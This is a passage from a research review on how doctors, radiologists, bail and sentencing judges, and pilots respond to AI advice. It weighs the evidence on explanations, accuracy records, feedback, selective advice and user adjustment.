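Explanations ought to be most useful when an AI system has a hidden bias. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians, who judged why patients had suddenly developed trouble breathing. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that diagnosed heart failure whenever the patient was obese. The explanations were heat maps over the chest X-ray, and for the biased models they highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the disease.

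Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without a heat map and 9.1 with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sound predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 points without a heat map and 4.4 with one. The heat maps showed evidence of the bias, but clinicians had to know that a highlight in the wrong place meant the model was unreliable, and most did not draw that conclusion.

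Cited sources should be easier to use, since a doctor can read a textbook passage and judge whether it supports the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had practised for at least ten years since their training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

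The physicians answered first, so their disagreements with the AI can be counted separately. In 219 decisions, the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

| | AI right, physician wrong at first | AI wrong, physician right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Physician judged that a source supported the AI | Corrected the answer in 93 of 121 cases | Gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases |
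| Physician judged that no source supported it | Corrected the answer in 17 of 50 cases | Gave up the right answer in 2 of 25 cases |

Chanda and colleagues stress the danger in the right-hand column, where physicians usually abandoned their own correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Such sources often covered the right disease or drug but lacked the fact needed to settle the question. A real citation on the right subject can therefore mislead even a specialist who reads it.

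The table also shows that physicians rejected right answers from the AI more often (61 times) than they gave up right answers of their own (17 times). They ended up right in 141 of the 219 disagreements, but would have been right in 171 if they had always copied the AI. Even in the 75 disagreements where no source seemed to support the AI's answer, it was right 50 times. The physicians could not have known this, since nobody told them how accurate the system was or whether any of their own answers had been right.

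Apparent support for the AI's advice mostly affected how often physicians changed their decisions. When they saw support, 93 of the 108 changes in the table (86%) were improvements, compared with 17 of 19 (89%) when they saw none. So the sources seem to have made physicians more willing to follow the AI without making each change more likely to be right.

The causes are uncertain, though. The physicians judged the sources after seeing the AI's answer, and those who found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. No group saw the answers without sources, so the experiment cannot show how many physicians would have switched without them. The figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

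Other research suggests that a doctor's agreement is poor evidence that an explanation is sound. In an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), a language model's explanations led physicians to agree more with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors. Chanda and colleagues cite earlier work in which heat maps led radiologists to accept both right and wrong diagnoses faster.

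### Evidence that doctors count twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) examined why specialists don't get more out of accurate advice by comparing what radiologists did with what probability theory would prescribe. The radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated how likely each disease was, with and without the AI's own probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

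The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave confident predictions and got worse when it gave uncertain ones. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes behind this. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, as Yaniv's students did with advice from one another. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent of their reading, when both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspect pneumonia, and the AI gives pneumonia a high probability because of the same shadow. She may take this as a second opinion and become much surer, although she has learned very little.

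The two mistakes call for different remedies. A radiologist who underrates the system needs evidence of its accuracy, while one who counts the same shadow twice needs to know what the system based its answer on, which an explanation could show. If a heat map showed that the AI had relied on the shadow she had already noticed, she would have reason not to become much surer. If it had relied on something she had overlooked, she could look again. Agarwal and colleagues showed only probabilities, so their experiment did not test this use of explanations.

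Jussupow and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, studied how trainees and experienced physicians reason when an AI contradicts them. The AI's advice was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Mistakes often began when physicians failed to monitor their own reasoning or the system's. Some relied on what they already believed about the case or about AI without returning to the patient's data. Others looked for evidence, but too superficially to settle the disagreement.

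An explanation will do little for a physician who has stopped searching, and it may make things worse when a physician is searching superficially, by giving them a plausible reason to stop.

### Experienced and inexperienced clinicians

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public without medical training to tell melanomas from moles. Explanations written by a language model raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. When the AI gave only its answer and confidence, the changes were smaller, at 8.6 and 14.6 points. Digital Health Insights reported the figures for explanations in August 2026.

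In a separate experiment by Xu and colleagues, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the skin condition in a photograph without a list of options or any information about the patient. Without the AI, they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised this by about 21 percentage points. Physicians who saw written explanations gained less than those who saw only the answer (17.7 points against 25.8), but that difference may be due to chance.

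When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, with or without an explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protected them. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, explanations become much less persuasive with clinical training but still have some effect.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The public started at about 70% accuracy, so their accuracy could fall a lot, whereas the physicians were nearly always wrong already. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have been misled, but her measured accuracy would not have fallen.

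The comparison with less experienced people has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning never right when the AI was wrong. But each participant saw only two or three wrong recommendations. Someone with an 11.5% chance of getting a case right would miss all of them about three-quarters of the time even if they ignored the AI. More students may therefore have been classed as deferential because they knew less about skin, rather than because they trusted the AI more.

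The explanations did help the physicians in one respect, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Without AI, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.08. With written explanations it was 0.49, and it held up better than with other displays when the AI was wrong. A family doctor who can tell when she may be wrong is more likely to refer the patient to a dermatologist, so this could matter even if her first diagnosis is no better.

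Research shows no simple relationship between experience and the use of AI advice. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 11 studies of whether experts act on AI advice differently from novices. In four, experts agreed with or followed the AI less often than novices did, and the other seven found no clear relationship. Findings about opinions were more consistent, with experts trusting AI less or thinking it less helpful in four of five studies. The review counts studies without weighing their size, and the studies defined experts in different ways. Most importantly for this report, experts who follow AI advice less often may not be less affected by the explanations given for it.

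The same review found that AI assistance improved the performance of experts and novices about equally in nine studies, helped novices more in six and helped experts more in two. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would gain from the AI, and radiologists who were less accurate on their own did not consistently gain more. The AI gave no reasons for its predictions, so the study tested only advice without explanations.

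Gaube's group compared specialists with other doctors more directly. According to Nagendran and colleagues' summary, explanations accompanying advice on chest X-rays improved the diagnoses of physicians who were not radiologists, but not those of radiologists. This fits the idea that explanations influence specialists less than other doctors. It could happen without any stubbornness on the specialists' part, because a circle drawn around a suspicious patch shows other physicians where to look, while a radiologist has usually looked there already.

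Explanations probably influence specialists less than novices, though the evidence is thin and much of it measures accuracy instead of changed decisions. The evidence is weaker still that specialists who change their minds do so in the right cases. The dermatology physicians followed well-sourced wrong answers most of the time, and the radiologists in Spitzer's trial copied wrong diagnoses as often with the AI's reasoning as without it.

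A doctor's job title is also a poor guide to which group she belongs in. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem, while Xu and colleagues describe primary care physicians as resilient in a similar task. Many general practitioners see few of the rarer skin diseases, so even one with 20 years in practice may be little better able than her patient to check an AI's explanation of a photograph of an unusual rash.

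## Experiments on proven accuracy, feedback and selective advice

A doctor who can't judge an AI system's reasons for a diagnosis can still ask how often the system has been right. A hospital or an army could also show experts their own error rates, limit the system's advice to some cases, or let experts adjust its answers. Researchers have tested all four approaches, but mostly on students and people recruited online, who had no professional standing in the task.

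### Stated and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) compared the effects of a model's stated accuracy and its results in use. They asked 1,994 people online to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. For each of 40 real dates, participants read about the pair, made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own.

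Some participants had read that the model was right either 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time, and the rest had read nothing about its accuracy. Halfway through, a screen showed everyone their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The model made the same predictions for every group, so differences between the groups came from what they had read.

Yin and colleagues calculated switching rates only from cases where the person and the model disagreed. In the first half, people who had read a figure of 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than those who had read a lower figure or none. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching rates in the first half and 1.4% after the halfway screen. In a follow-up with 757 people, some saw a halfway score of 55%. Whether these people had first read 60% or 90% no longer made a detectable difference.

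People who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80% did not start following it less, probably because they compared its score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. An exploratory analysis supports this explanation. It covered 146 participants who had read that the model was right 60% of the time and had scored higher than that themselves, but then learned that the model had outscored them. The rate at which they switched to the model's answer rose by 11 to 15 percentage points.

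If experts make the same comparison, seeing both scores would calibrate their reliance on the software, because a radiologist who outperforms it would follow it less and one who only thinks she does would follow it more. But the participants were predicting romantic interest, which takes no special expertise, and at most ten cents depended on each answer. A surgeon with 20 years' practice might dismiss a poor score over 20 cases as bad luck.

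A stated accuracy figure can also raise people's trust when it shouldn't. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trying to detect deception trusted a machine's predictions more when told it was right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, than when told nothing about its accuracy. The increase almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which used a similar task, found that guidelines and a statement of accuracy did not significantly raise trust, so the effect may not be reliable. The West Point cadets who switched more often for an "extensively tested" adviser were not given a percentage.

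### When people see the system make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested what happens when people see a model's individual mistakes, which an overall score doesn't show. In the first of its five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

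One group of participants saw how 15 of the model's forecasts had turned out. A second group made 15 forecasts and saw their own results, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's forecasts for ten more students.

The model was more accurate on average in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they forecast students' success, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This was true even of the 741 participants who had seen the model's results beside a person's, although the model had done better for 610 of them.

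People lost confidence in the model more readily than in themselves. In the first study, participants who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 for those who had seen only the model's results. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 for those who had seen no results and 2.47 for those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

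It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model, because they had expected far too much of it. In a larger version of the airline task, with 1,036 people, those who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people actually got about 2.

In another of the studies, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and seeing the model's results also made them less likely to choose the model. Pride in one's own work therefore can't fully explain the preference for human forecasts.

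In one of the studies, Dietvorst and colleagues also changed how confident people felt by randomly assigning 206 participants to different bonus rules, some of which paid out for much less precise forecasts. People with the easier target were more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 against 2.67) and chose the model less often, although they thought no worse of it. They were no more skilled than the others and would still have earned more by choosing the model.

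In the speed-dating experiment, by contrast, people followed the model more after seeing its score. The feedback may explain the difference. The speed-dating participants saw only a total after 20 cases, not which predictions were wrong, whereas the participants forecasting students' success saw the size of each error. The forecasters also had to let the model make all ten forecasts or none, while the speed-dating participants could decide case by case whether to accept its answer. Neither team tested which of these differences mattered.

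If the form of feedback is the reason, a hospital might do better to show doctors regular totals of the software's score and their own than to let them rely on memories of its worst mistakes. But totals can hide patterns doctors need to know about, such as a program making most of its errors on obese patients.

Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Yu and colleagues in which people used an automated system to find faulty items on a simulated production line. A failure affected people's trust more than a success did, but their trust eventually stabilised at a level that reflected the system's accuracy. A commander who sees only a few recommendations a year may never see enough of them for this to happen.

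### Feedback on the expert's own errors

An AI's good track record won't persuade an expert who wrongly believes that her own is better, such as an officer who is right in 70% of cases but thinks she is right in 90%. She needs to learn about her own errors.

That may be hard to teach. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no results thought that 37% of their forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the truth. Those who had seen how 15 of their own forecasts turned out thought 27% would. Judging by the bonuses, about 14% did, so the feedback corrected less than half of the overestimate. It also didn't make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts over the model's.

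These participants were novices with little reason to defend their ability to forecast students' careers. People who know a subject well may be harder to persuade. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which expertise led people to rely less on algorithmic forecasts and to perform worse.

Professionals may also get less feedback than these participants did. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turned out. A hospital could provide feedback by testing doctors on old scans with confirmed diagnoses. The results would be more useful if they were broken down by type of case. A radiologist may be excellent at fractures and much weaker at early tumours, so a single overall score would do little to help her decide when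 to defer to the software.

Software can also use an expert's record without showing it to her. Wolczynski and colleagues cite Noti and Chen (2023) on systems that learn when their advice is likely to improve on a person's own decision and give it only then. They also cite later research in which tailoring when to give advice to each person's strengths made the advice more likely to improve on that person's first answer.

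### Advice on some cases only

People still have to accept the advice a selective AI gives. Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. They had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. One group got advice on all eight decisions. The other group had read that the AI would advise only when its input was judged beneficial. For two decisions chosen at random, this group saw only "No advice available."

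Both groups got advice on the last two decisions. On these, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not picked, so the acceptance rates are also the rates at which participants switched from their own choice.

| | AI advised on every decision | AI withheld advice twice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (top 30%, 115 people) | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

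The effect of withholding advice differed significantly between self-rated experts and everyone else (p = 0.016 after adjusting for other factors). The drop among everyone else could be due to chance.

Selective advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often the self-rated experts accepted advice when their first answer was wrong. In those cases, experts who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those who had some advice withheld accepted it 61% of the time before the first time it was withheld and 67% afterwards. These figures come from only 182 decisions, and the decline among experts who always got advice was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.082).

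Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote reasons for all the advice. Self-rated experts who got advice with reasons every time still rejected most of the final recommendations. Giving advice less often appears to have made similar reasons more effective. Nobody got recommendations without reasons, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the reasons.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to the mental burden on confident people, who tire from having to keep weighing the AI's answers against their own. Self-rated experts who had some advice withheld reported less mental effort than those who always got it (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), while everyone else reported the same effort either way.

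However, the paper estimates that lower burden raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a difference of about 15. The paper also reports almost no remaining effect after accounting for burden, but that figure pools the self-rated experts with everyone else. The two groups responded in opposite directions, so their effects could have cancelled out. Participants also rated their effort after finishing, and those who had accepted the advice may have remembered the work as easier.

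Another possible explanation is that the comparison group had reason to pay less attention to the AI over time. In place of the two gaps, its members got advice that pointed them to a different good option, even if they had already chosen a good one. Wolczynski and colleagues found that people who had faced more of these disagreements did not accept less advice later. But only about half of the 115 self-rated experts were in the comparison group, too few for a reliable test.

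Participants needed no credentials, and the session lasted about 15 minutes. Their opinion of their own expertise predicted how they responded to selective advice, but their actual accuracy did not. Wolczynski and colleagues expect credentialed professionals to respond similarly because such professionals also tend to be confident. They cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using an AI's results because weighing them took too much effort. That makes their expectation plausible for doctors, but the field researchers did not test whether less advice would have helped.

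A gap in the advice could also be dangerous if people misread it. An officer who sees no warning about a building might assume that the software checked it and found no civilians, when it had too little data to judge whether any were there. The display would need to distinguish between these two cases.

### Letting people adjust the answer

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, gave people some control over a model's forecasts. They asked 288 people in a university laboratory to forecast students' scores on a maths test. Everyone learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to rely entirely on either the model's forecasts or their own, 32% chose the model's. The share choosing the model was 76% when they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule it on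 10 of the 20 students.

In a second study, with 816 people online, participants were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Without this option, 47% chose the model, compared with 68% when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles and 71% when the limit was 5 or 10. People often make an algorithm's forecasts worse by adjusting them, but participants who had the option still did better overall because more of them used the model.

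In a third study, people who could adjust the algorithm's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose the algorithm again. This suggests that the benefit can outlast the first decision, which matters because seeing the algorithm's errors had made many people reluctant to use it in the earlier research.

Asking people to correct a system can lower their trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who had corrected an image-detection system reported trusting it less than people who had not. The study detected no difference in trust between those who saw the system improve and those who didn't. Searching for mistakes may make them more memorable, whereas people adjusting a forecast don't yet know whether it is wrong. The finding concerns reported trust, so the people who made corrections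 may still have followed the system as often as the others did.

Letting experts adjust a recommendation suits drug doses better than decisions to fire, because a doctor can lower a recommended dose slightly but an officer cannot partly approve a strike. Some participants could overrule only half of the forecasts, but no army could defend a similar limit, because an officer who had used up her overrides would have to approve a strike that she believed was wrong.

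None of these participants was an expert with a firm view of the right answer. An intensive-care consultant whose software let her change a dose by only 2% would probably see this as a token gesture.

### How much a clean record proves

A track record shown to an expert needs enough cases to support the claim it makes. Suppose a system has made no errors in n independent cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is

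(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. For small error rates, the answer is close to

p = 3 / n

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 95% confidence, 30 clean cases therefore rule out only error rates above about 10%. A system that is wrong one time in ten would still get through 30 cases without an error about 4% of the time.

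| Cases without an error | Error rate that the record still allows | Time to collect them at two cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15 months |
| 100 | 3% | about 4 years |
| 300 | 1% | 12.5 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 125 years |

The officer who thinks she is right in 90% of cases would therefore need to see the system handle about 30 cases without an error before she could be confident that it was at least as accurate as she believes she is. One error among the 30 would raise the upper limit on its error rate to about 15%. Likewise, if she remembers making 30 correct decisions and no mistakes, she can't rule out an error rate of 10% for herself, even if her memory is accurate.

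These figures hold only if the cases are independent and someone learned the right answer in every one, which is often impossible with strikes. Thirty images of the same convoy from one drone flight share the same light, camera angle and vehicles, so they may be little better as evidence than a single image. Collision-avoidance software on a fighter jet can build a long record because it runs on every flight, but software that recommends strikes on headquarters buildings may have only a few real cases.

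Comparing an expert with a system takes many cases too. Suppose the system is right 85% of the time and the officer 70%, and their errors are independent. If both answer 20 cases, she still has about a one in six chance of scoring at least as well as the system. She would then have misleading evidence that she doesn't need it. Yin and colleagues also warn that people may wrongly distrust an accurate model if it does badly on the first few cases they see.

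The formula also depends on conditions staying the same. If an enemy starts disguising its tanks or a developer updates the software, the old results may no longer apply. An army could start a new record under the new conditions, but 30 cases would leave a wide margin of doubt, however many cases came before.

### Explanations compared with accuracy

None of the experiments described so far gave the same credentialed experts both the AI's track record and an explanation of its recommendations, then measured which changed more decisions. Some studies have compared the two in other ways.

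*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) varied how accurate a classifier was and how faithfully its explanations reflected how it worked. It measured trust by how far people changed their answers towards the classifier's and away from the truth. Every version with 97% accuracy scored higher than every version with 76%. Among the 97% versions, reported trust averaged 2.7 with both high- and low-fidelity explanations. Accuracy therefore affected trust more than explanation fidelity did, although on this measure greater trust also meant adopting more of the classifier's errors.

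The explanations there differed in quality, and their effect may have been larger if compared with no explanation at all. In *In AI We Trust?* (2019), people recruited online read about imagined uses of AI in decisions. They rated their trust higher when the AI was interpretable, and also when they learned how it had been trained and tested. They made no decisions with the AI's help, so the study can't show which kind of information would have changed their decisions.

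In one study that Yin and colleagues describe, Kennedy and colleagues asked people to choose between models for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. Stated accuracy, the source of the algorithm and the amount of training data generally influenced their choices more than transparency did. In another, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no evidence that people followed a model more when they could see how it worked, but seeing this affected how well they noticed its mistakes. An explanation might therefore matter to an expert even if it doesn't make her more willing to follow the system.

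Direct comparisons are rare partly because few researchers test explanations on people. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (Alarcon and Capiola, 2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, cites findings that fewer than 1% of studies on explainable AI involve users interacting with the models.

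## Records of systems in use in hospitals, courts and armed forces

Records from workplaces show how experts treat advice when mistakes have consequences and after they have had months or years to form an opinion of the system. In an experiment, by contrast, a radiologist who ignores the software harms nobody and will probably never use it again. Workplace records are scarce. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, notes that most radiology studies test algorithms in isolation, not how radiologists work with them.

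Workplace records also have problems that experiments avoid. Hospitals don't assign software at random, so two departments that use it differently may also differ in their patients, equipment and workload. Many records omit what the expert thought before seeing the advice. The hospital and court studies below each avoid one of these problems, because the radiologists reached their own view before looking at the AI's, and the courts assigned cases to judges almost at random.

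### Three radiology departments

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months of 2019 watching 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. All were licensed doctors or senior fellows with a job offer. The researchers recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses in three departments, each with its own AI tool. None of the tools gave reasons for its results, and in every department the results differed from the radiologist's first view in most observed cases.

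| | Lung nodules | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool showed | Circles on a CT scan | Shapes on a mammogram | An age in years and months |
| What the radiologist could check it against | Many thin slices, adjustable contrast, older scans | Eight images, older mammograms, medical records | One hand X-ray and a textbook |
| Workload | Heavy | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight bone ages among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
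| Usual response to a disagreement | Checked the result and regularly changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the result and dismissed it | Looked again and kept the first answer |

When the tool circled something unexpected, a chest radiologist would zoom in, scroll through the neighbouring slices, change the contrast and look for the same spot on older scans. A blood vessel continues from slice to slice while a nodule stops abruptly, so the radiologist could often tell from the scan which one the tool had circled. One doctor checked three circles on areas he had passed over, overruled one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the tool failed to load for another doctor, she phoned the technician and put the case aside while she waited for the tool.

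The breast radiologists also had plenty of evidence to consult but little time to consult it, and their tool often marked tissue they considered harmless. If a doctor saw something worrying that the tool had not marked, she would send the patient for a biopsy anyway, so the lack of a mark could not change her decision.

The radiologists rarely adopted the bone-age tool's answer, even though the tool had already entered it in their reports. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9 years, while the tool's estimate was closer to 10. She looked at the same X-ray and textbook again, found nothing new and kept her estimate. The textbook has one picture for each year of age, so the radiologists could not use it to check an answer such as "11 years 8 months".

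Confidence doesn't explain which radiologists used the AI's advice. The chest and breast radiologists both constantly doubted their own judgement, but only the chest radiologists regularly used the advice. The bone-age radiologists thought their task was straightforward until the tool contradicted them. Junior and senior doctors used the tools similarly, and all three departments viewed AI favourably. Wolczynski and colleagues blame the effort of weighing the results. That explanation fits the breast department better than the bone-age department, where the doctors had almost nothing to weigh the results against.

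In effect, the chest radiologists made their own explanations from the source data. Checking also showed them, case by case, how well the tool performed. It sometimes found a real nodule they had missed, and one radiologist gave this as her reason for always going back to it. The breast radiologists seldom checked closely enough to discover a mistake of their own, and they lacked full feedback on what later happened to their patients.

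A leader of AI research at the hospital told Lebovitz and colleagues, "I don't think you need to do any explaining", as long as users can see that a tool performs well. Lebovitz and colleagues consider this view out of touch with how professionals work, because all three tools had good published results and two departments ignored them. But published results may not measure what users doubt. Earlier studies had found that the bone-age tool agreed with radiologists on whether a child was "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases. The hospital's radiologists were comparing exact ages, and two different ages can both be normal. A record of how often the tool's age was within a year of the confirmed one might have persuaded them more, but there was no way to confirm a bone age.

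The study can't show whether explanations would have persuaded the doctors, because no department had any. Software existed that could highlight the parts of an X-ray behind a bone-age estimate, but the hospital had not installed it. The study also doesn't show which doctors were right. Dismissing the marks may have saved the breast radiologists time without harming patients, or it may have led them to miss tumours.

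### Judges who overrule a risk score

American bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial, and many of them receive a computed risk score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. In each case, the judge read a report that recommended release or detention and gave two scores from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest. The report also listed every factor behind the scores, such as age at first arrest and number of previous convictions, so the judges always had an explanation. They had also been trained in how the scoring worked.

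The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Because the system recommended release in about 84% of cases, overrides in the two directions were roughly equal in number, so the difference in rates doesn't by itself show that the judges were lenient. The study also counts defendants who could not pay their bail as detained, so some of the overrides happened because a judge set bail that the defendant couldn't afford.

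The judges' release rate drops by nearly 14 percentage points at the point where the system's recommendation changes from release to detain. Defendants just above and just below that line are much alike, so the change in recommendation probably altered many decisions. But nobody recorded what the judges thought before they read the report, so a switching rate cannot be calculated.

To find out whether overriding helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

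cost of overriding = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or face a new arrest, a rate of 17.5%. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 12 of those would have done the same, its rate is 15%, and overriding it raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points. The comparison holds the release rate fixed because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, however well she chooses them.

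Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, so Angelova and colleagues relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges on the same shift. Some judges release almost everyone with a low score, and the behaviour of those defendants shows how low-scoring defendants generally behave, including those whom stricter judges would have detained. Where no judge released everyone in a group, the researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would have happened if one had.

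On average, overriding raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The study estimates that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that the other 10% did better. It also estimates that nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify reliably which judges beat the algorithm, so a court could not use them to decide whose overrides to allow. The 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* also reports the 90% figure.

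The judges who beat the algorithm were similar to the rest in years of experience, politics and demographics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Neither seniority nor professional standing, which everyone in the study had, was much of a guide to skill.

Both groups used the listed factors in much the same way and overrode the algorithm about equally often. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to race and similar characteristics, while the stronger judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money.

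The list of factors let these judges see which facts the algorithm lacked, but most of them then relied on facts far less decisive than the broken leg in Meehl's example. An explanation of this kind shows a judge where her own knowledge might add something, but not whether that knowledge is any good. Because every judge saw the list, the study also can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

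Experience on the bench would not readily correct the mistake either, because a judge may hear that someone she released has been arrested again but can never find out whether someone she detained would have stayed out of trouble.

Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other professions. Managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and many physicians who departed from the guidelines for an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. But they also cite a finding that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

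### Overrides with another purpose

The bail study counts an override as a mistake if it leads to more misconduct, which is fair because the law there allows judges to consider only misconduct. In sentencing, judges can consider other factors too. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines sentencing in Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison.

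The scores influenced the judges. Offenders who only just qualified to be recommended for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who only just missed qualifying, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative received one. Stevenson and Doleac found no solid evidence that reoffending fell, and the judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The 2024 version of the study reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

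Much of the disagreement concerned young offenders. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of future crime, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. The chance of imprisonment for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points compared with older ones, but would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

A judge who keeps a 19-year-old with a high risk score out of prison may accept that he is likely to offend again and still think prison is wrong for him. Proof that the score is accurate would not change her decision, because she doesn't dispute that. An explanation showing that his age had raised the score would, if anything, give her a better reason to set it aside. A commander could disagree with a targeting system in the same way, by accepting that a building is an enemy command post but refusing to strike it because families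 live next door.

The Virginia judges also had less to gain from agreeing. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's own model explained under 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

### The collision-avoidance system on the F-16

The best military example of users coming to accept a system is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. If an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the software takes over the controls and pulls the jet up. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides the Air Force cleared for release in 2017, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots, although the system could save their lives and engineers had worked on it since at least 1983. By the time of the slides, it had four confirmed saves.

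Pilots had good reason to object, because a system that takes the controls by mistake during a low pass or a dogfight could ruin the manoeuvre or kill someone. In a 2016 case study, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on the system not activating when they didn't need it and on its pulling up as a pilot would. Training that demonstrated its reliability also mattered. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014), who studied the system's development, credit its success partly to close agreement between the engineers and the test pilots.

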